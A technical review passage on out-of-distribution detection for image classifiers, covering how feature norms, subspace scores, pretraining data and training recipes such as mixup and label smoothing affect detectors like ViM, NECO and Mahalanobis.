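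Park, Chai and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ID features became longer than OOD features during training, even when weight decay made all features shorter. They also proposed a "negative-aware" norm, designed to capture the deactivation of neurons as well as their activation.

Liu and Qin's geometric explanation is that features must move away from the origin to form the simplex of neural collapse. This is less convincing, because a simplex fixes the angles between class means and makes their lengths equal, but does not determine what that length is. A network could shrink the whole simplex and still satisfy the definition.

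Müller and Hein consider this finding specific to simple, over-trained networks. But they also found that a large fraction of OOD images had fairly small feature norms on SwinV2-B, a large pretrained transformer, so small OOD norms also occur outside simple networks.

Liu and Qin's results support part of each position. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the L1 norm alone had an AUROC of 78.9%, so OOD inputs usually did have smaller norms. But on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the norm did not identify OOD inputs well. This network is simple, so simplicity alone does not give OOD features smaller norms. OpenOOD trained it for only 100 epochs, so longer training might have produced the gap.

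In-distribution images can also have unusual norms. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) points out that a perfect image of a cat could look OOD because its feature norm is unusually high. In that paper, normalizing features before estimating their density substantially improved far-OOD detection. The direction of the norm difference therefore needs measuring on each checkpoint, with several kinds of OOD images.

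### Width, dimension and centring

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differ in several properties that affect these scores on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

| Property | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 2,048 | 768 |
| Directions that cannot affect any logit | At least 1,048 | Usually none |
| Room for a simplex of 1,000 class means, which needs 999 dimensions | Yes | No |
| ViM's default d | 1,000 | 512 |
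| Directions left for the residual | 1,048 | 256 |
| Sign of features | Never negative | Mixed |
| Usual last step before the classifier | Average pooling | Layer normalization |

An OOD feature on ResNet-50 can move far without changing any logit, as input A does in the three-class example. Nearly every movement changes some logit on ViT-B/16, so the residual partly repeats what the energy already measures. ViM's origin shift is also only approximate there, because 768 features generally cannot reproduce 1,000 separate biases.

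Width does not explain all the results. Adding the residual to the energy raised average AUROC by 12 points on both BiT and DeiT-B but by only 1 on ViT-B/16, even though DeiT-B is as narrow as ViT-B/16. Multiplying the NECO ratio by the largest logit gained Ben Ammar and colleagues 7 points on their ResNet-50 and only 2.5 on their ViT, although they suggest that ViT's narrow features are a reason to do it.

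Layer normalization limits the norm signal because, before its learned scale and shift, it gives every feature vector almost exactly the same length (√768 ≈ 27.7 for ViT-B/16). This is consistent with the norm improving NCI less on that network. The learned scale can still make norms differ, as they do strongly on DeiT3.

The subspace dimension d matters less on some networks than on others. Wang and colleagues found that ViM performed about equally well over a wide range of d on BiT and ViT. When a network has fewer features than classes, they recommend setting d between one third and two thirds of the number of features. For NECO on DeiT-B, the best d for one OOD set was 730 out of 768. That leaves only 38 directions outside the subspace, so NECO's ratio can do little to distinguish inputs.

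Centring matters most when features share a large common component, as nonnegative features do. Suppose every feature contains the same mean vector of length 3. An ID feature adds a vector of length 1 inside the subspace, and an OOD feature adds one of length 1 orthogonal to the subspace, both at right angles to the mean. After subtracting the mean, the ratio of projected length to full length is 1 for the ID feature and 0 for the OOD feature. Without subtraction, and with the mean's direction included in the subspace, the ratios are 1 and 0.95.

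The three methods also use different origins. ViM measures from −W⁺b and NECO's ratio from zero, while NCI measures angles from the training mean and the norm from zero. Zero is not necessarily the best origin. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that OOD features concentrate around one point and used the distance from that point as their score. If that point is far from zero, the feature norm, which measures from zero, uses the wrong origin.

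### Signs of a bad subspace

The residual score failed on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 when Ben Ammar and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. They used a 300-dimensional principal subspace for the network's 512 features, and the residual's AUROC was 46.0%, slightly worse than chance. Energy scored 75.3%, but adding the residual to make ViM lowered this to 67.6%.

NuSA, which divides the length of the part of a feature that W acts on by the feature's full length, scored 70.3% on the same network. Short OOD features could explain the difference, because they would have small residuals but not necessarily high ratios. But the two scores also use different subspaces, so the comparison can't show whether feature length is the cause.

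The first three symptoms below need only ID images to check, while the last two need some OOD images.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls when the classifier uses only the inside part of each feature | d is too small, so the residual contains class information | Increase d |
| Held-out ID images have much larger residuals than training images | Training features are more compact than new ones, which also makes α too large | Estimate the subspace and α on held-out images |
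| Residuals rise steadily with feature norm | The residual mostly reflects length | Divide the residual by the full length |
| ViM does worse than energy alone | OOD features do not leave the subspace, or they are too short | Drop the residual |
| The best d changes greatly between OOD sets | No single subspace separates ID from OOD features | Use a score that needs no subspace, such as NCI or nearest neighbours |

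## How pretraining data, objective and fine-tuning change the best detector

In 2021, the highest published AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier was about 85%. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) reached 96% with the existing Mahalanobis score by changing the network. They took models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 labelled classes, and fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100 without data augmentation.

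The table shows the results in percent. BiT models are ResNets, the hybrid feeds ResNet-50 features into a transformer, and MLP-Mixer uses fully connected layers instead of attention. All five models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The last column shows results with the datasets swapped, so CIFAR-10 is the ID data.

| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Mahalanobis AUROC | Softmax AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC, datasets swapped |
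|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 95.5 |
| BiT R101x3 | 91.6 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 94.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 95.5 | 91.9 | 98.4 |
| Hybrid R50 + ViT-B/16 | 91.7 | 96.2 | 92.1 | 98.5 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 97.9 |

The smaller BiT stayed below the earlier record despite being pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so that pretraining was not sufficient. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, did almost as well as the Vision Transformer, so attention was not necessary. The larger BiT was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16, but its AUROC was 5 points lower. Fort and colleagues suggest that architecture may explain this, although the models were also trained differently.

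### Which score suits which pretraining

In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) kept the architecture nearly fixed and varied the training. They tested 296 base-size Vision Transformers as ImageNet-1K classifiers. Of these, 222 had supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K, with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. The other 74 started from CLIP, and some were "soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned networks.

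They measured FPR95 on NINCO and on the 17 synthetic test sets described earlier. The results depended on both the pretraining and the kind of OOD image:

| Pretraining | NINCO | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, with labels | Mahalanobis is best, with FPR95 below 30% on the best networks | Maximum logit is near 0%, while Mahalanobis ranges from 0% to over 80% |
| ImageNet-1K only | Relative Mahalanobis is slightly better than plain Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis exceeds 65% on many networks |
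| CLIP | Maximum logit is best, and ReAct also works reasonably well | Maximum logit reaches 0% on many networks |

Mahalanobis and ViM commonly had FPR95 values above 90% on the CLIP networks. Müller and Hein suggest that CLIP's training objective, which compares images and captions by cosine similarity, gives the features a structure that is poorly suited to these scores.

The earlier study is no longer a good reason to rule out distance-based scores after CLIP pretraining, because it predates Mahalanobis++, which greatly improved detection on a CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) also found in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that normalized Mahalanobis scores had the lowest FPR95 of 21 detectors on two Vision Transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K directly after CLIP pretraining.

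The Fi-ImageNet-1k test set contains 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its thousand classes. One is a black-footed cat originally labelled as a lynx. These images are unusually hard to detect. Even the best combination of network and post-hoc detector accepted 64.4% of them as in-distribution.

ImageNet-21K pretraining doesn't guarantee that the Mahalanobis score will be best either. *In or Out?* reports the average FPR95 of a DeiT3-B with this pretraining on OOD datasets with ID images removed. It was 46.6% with the Mahalanobis score, 42.0% with ReAct and 40.4% with a score based on cosine similarity to the class means.

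### A fine-tuning setting that NINCO barely reveals

Müller and Hein's most detailed results cover 27 ViT-B/16 checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Each has two fine-tuned versions, with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03. The table averages their published FPR95 values by fine-tuning learning rate and pretraining weight decay.

| Pretraining weight decay | Fine-tuning learning rate | Maximum logit, NINCO | Mahalanobis, NINCO | Mahalanobis, synthetic images |
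|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 49.2 | 37.9 | 51.7 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 24.3 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 47.8 | 38.0 | 57.6 |

The setting in the last row is the best for the maximum logit on NINCO and the worst for the Mahalanobis score on both kinds of image. A comparison of these two detectors therefore depends partly on a learning rate that a paper may not report. The maximum logit accepted at most 2.3% of the synthetic images in any setting.

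Accuracy and NINCO results don't reliably reveal the problem. With a higher learning rate, one checkpoint's accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 83.9%, and its Mahalanobis FPR95 on NINCO rose only from 31.9% to 34.1%, but its FPR95 on synthetic images rose from 0% to 48.1%. The norm checks described earlier may help to find such failures.

For someone who can train the network, Müller and Hein recommend these steps:

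1. Pretrain on ImageNet-21K with the larger weight decay.
2. Among those checkpoints, choose one with high validation accuracy on the pretraining task.
3. Fine-tune it on ImageNet-1K with the smaller learning rate.
4. Use the Mahalanobis score.

Among networks that followed the first and third steps, those with higher pretraining accuracy tended to have lower FPR95 on NINCO (rank correlation −0.72). The best of these networks had an FPR95 of 28.5% on NINCO and 0% on the synthetic images. Müller and Hein suggest that weight decay helps organize the feature space and that a small learning rate preserves this organization, but don't test the explanation. The numerical settings come from one architecture and one fine-tuning schedule of 20,000 steps, so they may not suit other architectures or schedules.

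### Separating data, labels, size and fine-tuning

A downloaded "foundation model" often has more parameters than a standard classifier and was trained on more data with a different objective, and its user may train only a final linear layer. The available experiments only partly separate the effects of these four differences.

**Amount of data.** The best evidence comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison, which includes seven pairs of networks where one was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and the other was trained only on ImageNet-1K. In all seven pairs, the lowest FPR95 among the 21 detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1k was lower for the network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, by 4.7 points on average. The improvement was 10.7 points for ViT-B/16, 6.8 for ConvNeXt-B and only 1.3 for a DeiT3-B. With 655 test images, the standard error of each FPR95 value is nearly 2 points, so the smallest gains mean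 little individually.

In four of the seven pairs, the extra data did not change which detector had the lowest FPR95. In each of those four, the best detector was a relative Mahalanobis score, with or without normalization. The seven pairs don't isolate the effect of more images, because ImageNet-21K also adds thousands of labelled classes.

**Labels or self-supervision.** Fort and colleagues compared their labelled pretraining with DINO, a self-supervised method that uses no labels. They stopped fine-tuning the labelled network early so that its CIFAR-100 accuracy (88.7%) would be close to DINO's (89.0%). The labelled network had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 93.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.8% for DINO.

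This 4-point difference may not come from labels alone. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO checkpoint as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) lists DINO ViT-B/16 as trained on ImageNet-1K. If both papers used the same checkpoint, the network trained with labels also had much more pretraining data than DINO.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found that adding a stage of training on 12,000 labelled ImageNet classes between CLIP pretraining and ImageNet-1K fine-tuning lowered the best FPR95 by 3.4 points, while accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. The extra stage also adds images and training time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either.

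Pretraining labels are not essential if everything else is large enough. DINOv3-7B, a self-supervised network with 6.7 billion parameters, holds the record of 64.4% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, using a linear classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. EVA02-L came close, at 65.0%, with only 305 million parameters. It was pretrained first with masked-image modelling, in which a network learns to predict hidden parts of an image, and then with ImageNet-21K labels. ConvNeXtV2-L, which also combined masked-image modelling with labels, scored 67.8%. Because both networks used labels, neither result shows what masked-image modelling would achieve on its own.

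**Model size.** *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares three sizes of DINOv3 with the same stated pretraining dataset and no fine-tuning. It tests two detectors fitted without class labels. The first is a Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all ID features. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the ID features and uses the slope and curvature of the learned density to judge whether a feature is typical. The table shows AUROC with the 200-class ImageNet subset as ID data.

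| DINOv3 size | Mahalanobis, SSB-hard | Mahalanobis, NINCO | ReSCOPED, SSB-hard | ReSCOPED, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 71.4 | 70.0 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| Base | 79.5 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Large | 86.5 | 90.8 | 85.5 | 91.0 |

The effect of network size depended on the OOD dataset. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, moving from the small to the large network raised the Mahalanobis AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 86.4% to 97.0% but lowered it on SVHN from 99.7% to 98.3%.

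Barkley and colleagues conclude that detector choice matters less as networks grow, because the gap between their two detectors nearly disappears. Two detectors are too few to support this in general. On the much larger DINOv3-7B, Rozumnyi and colleagues' 21 detectors still had AUROCs between 52% and 81% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The plain Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 93.0%, which on its own might have suggested that the network was at fault. Normalization reduced this to 74.8%. The relative score had an FPR95 of 70.2%, or 64.4% after normalization.

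**Full fine-tuning or a linear probe.** A linear probe trains a new final layer and leaves the penultimate features unchanged. A detector that uses only those features, such as the Mahalanobis score, therefore gives the same results on a linear probe as on the pretrained network before fine-tuning.

Müller and Hein fine-tuned their 27 ImageNet-21K checkpoints on ImageNet-1K at two learning rates. Fine-tuning lowered Mahalanobis FPR95 on NINCO for every checkpoint at both rates, and the lowest value fell from 38.6% to 28.5%. On the synthetic images, fine-tuning at the higher rate made four checkpoints worse.

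A strong frozen network can perform nearly as well as a fine-tuned one. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on the frozen large DINOv3, compared with the 95.5% that Fort and colleagues obtained from a fine-tuned ViT-B/16. The frozen network was larger and pretrained differently, so fine-tuning DINOv3 might still improve its result.

### Why broad pretraining might help

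A classifier trained only on ID labels must learn to separate the ID classes, but its loss does not reward it for representing anything else. If the only classes were sunflowers and turtles, colour might be enough to separate them, and a yellow car's features could then be close to those of sunflowers. A network pretrained on thousands of classes, including vehicles, is more likely to represent wheels and windows. If fine-tuning preserves those features, the car can lie far from both ID classes in feature space.

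Fort and colleagues describe a similar idea in terms of shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on superficial cues that happen to work on the training data. Their example uses sunflowers and turtles from CIFAR-100 as ID classes and automobiles from CIFAR-10 as the OOD class. A small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100 gave the automobiles low Mahalanobis distances. A pretrained Vision Transformer separated the three classes before fine-tuning, but its Mahalanobis distances did not clearly separate the automobiles from the ID classes. After fine-tuning, the three classes were still separate and the distances also clearly separated the automobiles. The two networks differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

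An experiment that Fort and colleagues ran for another purpose is a better test. They trained a linear classifier on a network's features with a few labelled examples of each OOD class. This can show whether the features contain the information needed to recognize those classes, although the classifier is not a post-hoc detector because it needs OOD images. The table shows AUROC for their hybrid network with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data.

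| Examples per OOD class | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7 | 98.7 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 97.7 | 99.7 |

The pretrained features already contained directions that distinguish the OOD classes. Fine-tuning preserved these directions and made them easier to find with few examples. This also fits the weak neural collapse of fine-tuned Vision Transformers, whose features keep more variation than full collapse would allow.

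This experiment does not test the other half of the explanation, that training on ID labels alone discards such directions. Testing that would require the same linear classifier on a matching network without pretraining. If that classifier also did well, both networks would contain the information, and the advantage of pretraining would be that it makes the information easier for a detector that has never seen OOD data to use.

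Keeping many directions can also make detection worse, because some of them vary for reasons unrelated to the ID classes. This may be why the relative Mahalanobis score, which cancels directions that all classes share, helped so much on DINOv3-7B. On the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 in the same comparison, it was a point worse than the plain score. But the two scores were also almost equal on DINOv2-g, another frozen network (69.9% plain, 69.3% relative), so freezing the network can't fully explain the gain on DINOv3-7B.

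### Exposure to the OOD classes during pretraining

Test-set leakage could also explain these results. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on the full dataset may have seen the supposedly unknown classes, possibly even the same photographs, with their correct labels.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. Krumpl and colleagues argue that exposure can inflate pretrained networks' scores on ImageNet-OOD, a set of about 31,800 images from 637 ImageNet-21K classes. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) builds its tests from 12,563 ImageNet-21K classes. It removes the ImageNet-1K classes and their broader and narrower categories, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is an ID class. This prevents overlap with the ID classes, but the test classes can still appear in the pretraining data. The objection also applies to Fort and colleagues'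 main experiment, since ImageNet contains cats, ships and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

OpenOOD's rules are stricter about deliberately training on OOD images than about pretraining. Zhang and colleagues require any extra OOD images used in training to come from different classes than the OOD test images, because overlap in the first version of OpenOOD had turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. They also evaluated CLIP and DINOv2, as exceptions to the usual requirement that a classifier train only on ID images.

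Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, but it may still include images of the OOD classes. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), DINOv2's developers assembled its 142 million pretraining images by searching a large pool for pictures similar to those in a list of curated datasets. If a benchmark draws on one of those datasets, or on similar images, DINOv2 may have been trained on unlabeled images of the benchmark's OOD classes.

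A direct test would pretrain the same network twice on ImageNet-21K, once without the SSB-hard classes and once without an equal number of other classes. No published results of this kind were found. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results allow only an indirect check. The table shows the lowest FPR95 among their 21 detectors on NINCO and on the two datasets drawn from ImageNet-21K.

| Network | ImageNet-21K labels in pretraining | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | SSB-hard |
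|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 59.4 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| DINOv2-g, linear probe | No | 29.3 | 40.7 | 48.5 |
| DINOv3-7B, linear probe | No | 18.1 | 38.4 | 51.4 |
| SwinV2-B | Yes | 32.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 26.3 | 35.5 | 46.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 24.2 | 33.5 | 49.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Yes | 17.0 | 25.7 | 41.8 |
| EVA02-L | Yes | 16.9 | 18.8 | 33.1 |

DINOv3-7B and ConvNeXtV2-L have almost the same FPR95 on NINCO, but ConvNeXtV2-L's is 13 points lower on ImageNet-OOD and 10 points lower on SSB-hard. Exposure to labels for the classes in those two datasets would produce this pattern. But ResNet-50 doesn't fit it, because its FPR95 rises by only 5 points from NINCO to ImageNet-OOD, about as much as SwinV2-B's. DINOv2-g's rise from NINCO to SSB-hard is also similar to the rise for networks with ImageNet-21K labels. The networks also differ in size, objective and fine-tuning,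 and Rozumnyi and colleagues don't present the table as evidence about exposure.

Exposure is unlikely to explain all the benefit of pretraining. Starting from ImageNet weights also greatly improved ViM on Krumpl and colleagues' sorting-machine photographs. ImageNet may include some of the same foods, but it doesn't show them under those conditions.

In another case, Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to predict masked characters in bacterial DNA and then fine-tuned it on ten known classes. Mahalanobis AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network, though part of this gain may come from the change of architecture. The pretraining data included unlabelled sequences from some bacteria outside the known classes, but none from the 60 OOD test classes.

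Whether exposure is a flaw depends on the inputs the detector will receive. A photo service that gets pictures of ordinary objects outside its label set can legitimately benefit from a network that learned those objects in pretraining, but a factory looking for a new kind of defect can't count on that benefit. Images from the factory's own equipment are a better test for it than any set drawn from ImageNet-21K, and even a few dozen could show whether a detector's lead on SSB-hard carries over.

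## Auditing the training recipe: augmentation, mixup, label smoothing and distillation

Two checkpoints with the same architecture and training images can suit different detectors, because the training recipe also shapes the features and logits. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured this effect by running 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 checkpoints trained only on ImageNet-1K. The most accurate checkpoint had the second-lowest average AUROC.

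### Fifty-six recipes for one architecture

One checkpoint follows the original ResNet-50 recipe and serves as the baseline. Of the others, 22 use various augmentations, 10 follow newer recipes meant for high accuracy, and 15 use adversarial training, which trains on images altered to fool the network. Seven use contrastive or self-supervised learning and then train a classifier on top with labels, and one keeps random convolutional filters fixed. None of the recipes was designed to improve OOD detection.

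The eight OOD sets are OpenOOD's five ImageNet sets, two sets of small greyscale images (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST), and synthetic images. Default detector settings usually suit the standard recipe, so Krumpl and colleagues retuned the settings for every checkpoint, using validation images that included OOD examples. Someone who keeps the defaults could see larger failures than the ones below.

The table shows some results, in percent, from the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*. AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all detectors and OOD sets. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

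| Recipe | ID accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19 | 3.62 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| AutoAugment | 77.52 | 2.74 | 89.54 | 40.22 |
| RegMixup | 76.69 | 2.94 | 88.14 | 45.87 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.37 | 6.53 | 79.02 | 63.43 |
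| timm A1 | 80.14 | 8.71 | 84.65 | 57.85 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 43.78 | 75.69 | 69.05 |
| timm D | 79.95 | 2.97 | 83.47 | 57.26 |
| Torchvision v2 | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

AugMix and AutoAugment are the only recipes with a higher average AUROC than the baseline, and they lead by less than 0.7 points. One adversarial checkpoint has a perturbation strength of zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Its AUROC is 0.17 points below the baseline's, so random variation between training runs may be small, but one extra run is little evidence.

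Networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. Eight of the 56 networks have accuracies between 77.3% and 77.7%, but their AUROCs range from 79.0% to 89.7%. The networks trained with the timm recipes A1 and A1h differ by 0.01 points in accuracy and 9 points in AUROC.

The study fixes the architecture and the training data, but it doesn't isolate the effects of individual training settings. Krumpl and colleagues used checkpoints that other people had trained, and many of those recipes change several settings at once. Two of the 56 checkpoints may be the same network, because their accuracy and calibration error match to two decimal places.

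### Whether accuracy predicts detection

Krumpl and colleagues found that average AUROC rises with accuracy up to the baseline's 76.19% and then declines. The Spearman correlation between AUROC and accuracy is 0.38 for accuracies below the baseline's, −0.082 for accuracies at or above it, and 0.04 overall.

These correlations look weak partly because they pool results from all detectors and OOD categories, which differ greatly. The pattern is clearer in the published averages for each network. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is 0.96 among the 15 adversarially trained networks and −0.54 among the 26 networks more accurate than the baseline.

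The rise comes mainly from adversarial training. Stronger perturbations lower accuracy and compress the gaps between logits, which lowers AUROC too. Within the augmentation, self-supervised and newer-recipe groups, the pooled correlation between accuracy and AUROC was not significant. The rise is therefore weak evidence that making an ordinary network more accurate will improve its OOD detection.

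Earlier studies disagreed about whether accuracy predicts out-of-distribution detection, partly because they compared different networks. Vaze and colleagues (2022) reported that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes are also better at recognizing unknown ones. Galil and colleagues (2023) found a similar correlation across many pretrained networks when using maximum softmax probability as the detection score. Krumpl and colleagues object that both studies varied the architecture and mostly used softmax probability or a few other basic scores. A larger network could improve both accuracy and detection, producing a correlation even if changing the training recipe did not improve both.

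Humblot-Renaux and colleagues (2024) studied networks of several architectures trained on small datasets with incorrect labels. The label noise kept accuracy between low and baseline levels, a range in which Krumpl and colleagues also find a positive correlation between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection performance.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that detection improved with accuracy on small datasets but got worse with accuracy on large ones. The small-dataset models were ResNet-18s with accuracies of about 91% to 96%, while accuracies on the large datasets were about 66% to 80%. These results are averages over several scores, including softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and ReAct.

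Their comparison covers only ordinary cross-entropy, two versions of Outlier Exposure (which trains on extra images labelled as outliers) and ARPL (which learns points far from the known classes), so it cannot show what mixup or a longer schedule would do. Their large-scale benchmark also includes corrupted and restyled ImageNet photographs as shifts to detect, whereas Krumpl and colleagues test only for new classes.

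The four findings are compatible if accuracy itself has no fixed effect on detection. Removing label noise or weakening adversarial perturbations can improve both accuracy and detection, while mixup can improve accuracy but worsen detection.

Accuracy does have one direct effect, because detectors often confuse misclassified ID images with OOD images. If a is the accuracy, the overall AUROC is

a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified),

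where each term compares one group of ID images with the OOD images. For softmax probability, Krumpl and colleagues report averages of 90.72% for correctly classified images and 67.70% for misclassified ones. With both values fixed, raising accuracy from 76.19% to 80.92% would add only 1.1 points to AUROC. For nearest-neighbour distance, whose averages are 89.13% and 83.96%, it would add 0.2. The torchvision v2 recipe makes exactly this gain in accuracy but lowers average AUROC by 14.7 points, so its effects on the features and logits far outweigh the benefit of having fewer errors.

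Both AUROCs also rise and then fall as accuracy increases, and the correlation between them is 0.87. A change in the number of misclassified images therefore cannot explain the decline.

### How soft targets change the logits

Ordinary cross-entropy training uses a hard target, which puts all the probability on the correct class. Three common techniques soften it:

- Label smoothing moves a share β of the probability to a uniform distribution u over all classes, so the target becomes (1 − β)y + βu. A typical β is 0.1.
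- Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel, as (1 − λ)x + λx₁, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and blends the labels according to the area of each.

With four classes and a picture of a cat, the targets might look like this. The last two columns show the logit gaps that would make the softmax output equal the target.

| Target | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship | Cat–dog gap | Cat–car gap |
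|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Label smoothing, β = 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Mixup or CutMix with 30% dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | Unlimited |
| Both | 0.655 | 0.295 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 3.27 |

Each finite gap is the logarithm of the ratio between two target probabilities. Widening the gap always lowers the loss under a hard target, but raises it under a smoothed target once the gap is too wide. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, label smoothing alone gives a gap of about 9.1.

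The gradient shows the same limit. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is p − y, the predicted probability minus the target. If the network already gives the cat a probability of 0.95, the derivative is −0.05 with a hard target, so gradient descent raises the cat logit. With a smoothed target of 0.925 it is +0.025, so gradient descent lowers the logit. Xiong and colleagues prove that a single gradient step never raises the largest logit more with label smoothing or mixup than with hard targets.

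Xiong and colleagues prove that detection by maximum logit gets worse when ID logits shrink by a larger fraction than OOD logits. Suppose a typical ID input has a maximum logit of 20 and an OOD input has 16. If both fall by 30%, to 14 and 11.2, the ID input still ranks higher, so smaller logits do not necessarily harm detection. If the ID logit falls by 40% and the OOD logit by 20%, to 12 and 12.8, the order reverses.

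They then measured these losses in ResNet-18s trained on the 200-class ImageNet subset. Label smoothing and mixup both reduced ID logits by a larger fraction than OOD logits, probably because soft targets directly limit the logits of training images, which ID test images resemble more closely than OOD images do.

Random erasing and TrivialAugment, two augmentations that leave the labels unchanged, had little effect on the logits. The first blanks out part of an image, and the second applies one random transformation, such as a change in brightness. Training longer, averaging the weights over training and changing the weight decay also made little difference to detection by maximum logit or nearest neighbours.

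Wang and colleagues tested mixup on a smaller scale, with ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and results averaged over five runs. Mixup raised accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81% but lowered AUROC on six OOD datasets, including SVHN and Textures. Energy went from the best of the three scores tested to the worst, with its AUROC falling from 94.5% to 83.5%. AUROC fell from 94.4% to 86.6% for maximum logit and from 93.4% to 87.8% for softmax probability.

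Mixup did not hurt the same three scores in the other tests, where the OOD inputs were unfamiliar classes from CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet. Average AUROC for energy rose slightly, from 90.3% to 90.6%. Some other scores fell by small amounts, such as energy combined with ReAct, which dropped from 90.1% to 88.1%. On these small datasets, mixup mainly hurt the detection of images that look very different from the training data.

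### How the recipe changes the features

Softer targets can also change the features themselves. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares four ResNet-50s on ImageNet test images. The feature measurements below are relative to torchvision v2, which combines mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and other changes. The FPR95 values use iNaturalist as OOD data.

| Measurement | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix | Torchvision v2 |
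|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average feature norm | 2.91 | 2.22 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Share of activations below 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| FPR95, maximum logit | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| FPR95, ReAct | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |

Features become shorter from left to right, and the v2 network has roughly a hundred times the baseline's share of near-zero activations. It also has twice the baseline's effective number of dimensions, which is high when variance is spread evenly over many directions. Krumpl and colleagues describe the shorter, sparser features as compression, but the v2 features are not confined to fewer directions.

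ReAct does better than the maximum logit on the first three networks but worse on v2. Krumpl and colleagues found that the activation pattern ReAct depends on changed progressively across the four networks.

### Specialists and steadier detectors

Krumpl and colleagues divided the variance in AUROC among its possible sources to measure how much the right detector depends on the training recipe. The OOD category explained 34.22% of the variance, the interaction between network and detector 21.05%, differences between networks alone 9.69%, and differences between detectors alone 7.08%.

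The interaction is the part of a network-detector pair's score that the network's and detector's average scores don't explain. Suppose a network averages 5 points below the overall mean and a detector averages 3 points above it. Without an interaction, the pair would score about 2 points below the mean. If it scores 20 points below, the interaction accounts for about 18 of those points.

With 56 networks and 21 detectors, some interaction would appear by chance. The unexplained variance in the published analysis suggests that chance would account for about 2.5 of the 21 percentage points, so most of the interaction is real. Leaving out the near-OOD data, on which most detectors perform poorly, raises the interaction's share to about a third. These percentages depend on which networks, detectors and OOD sets the study includes.

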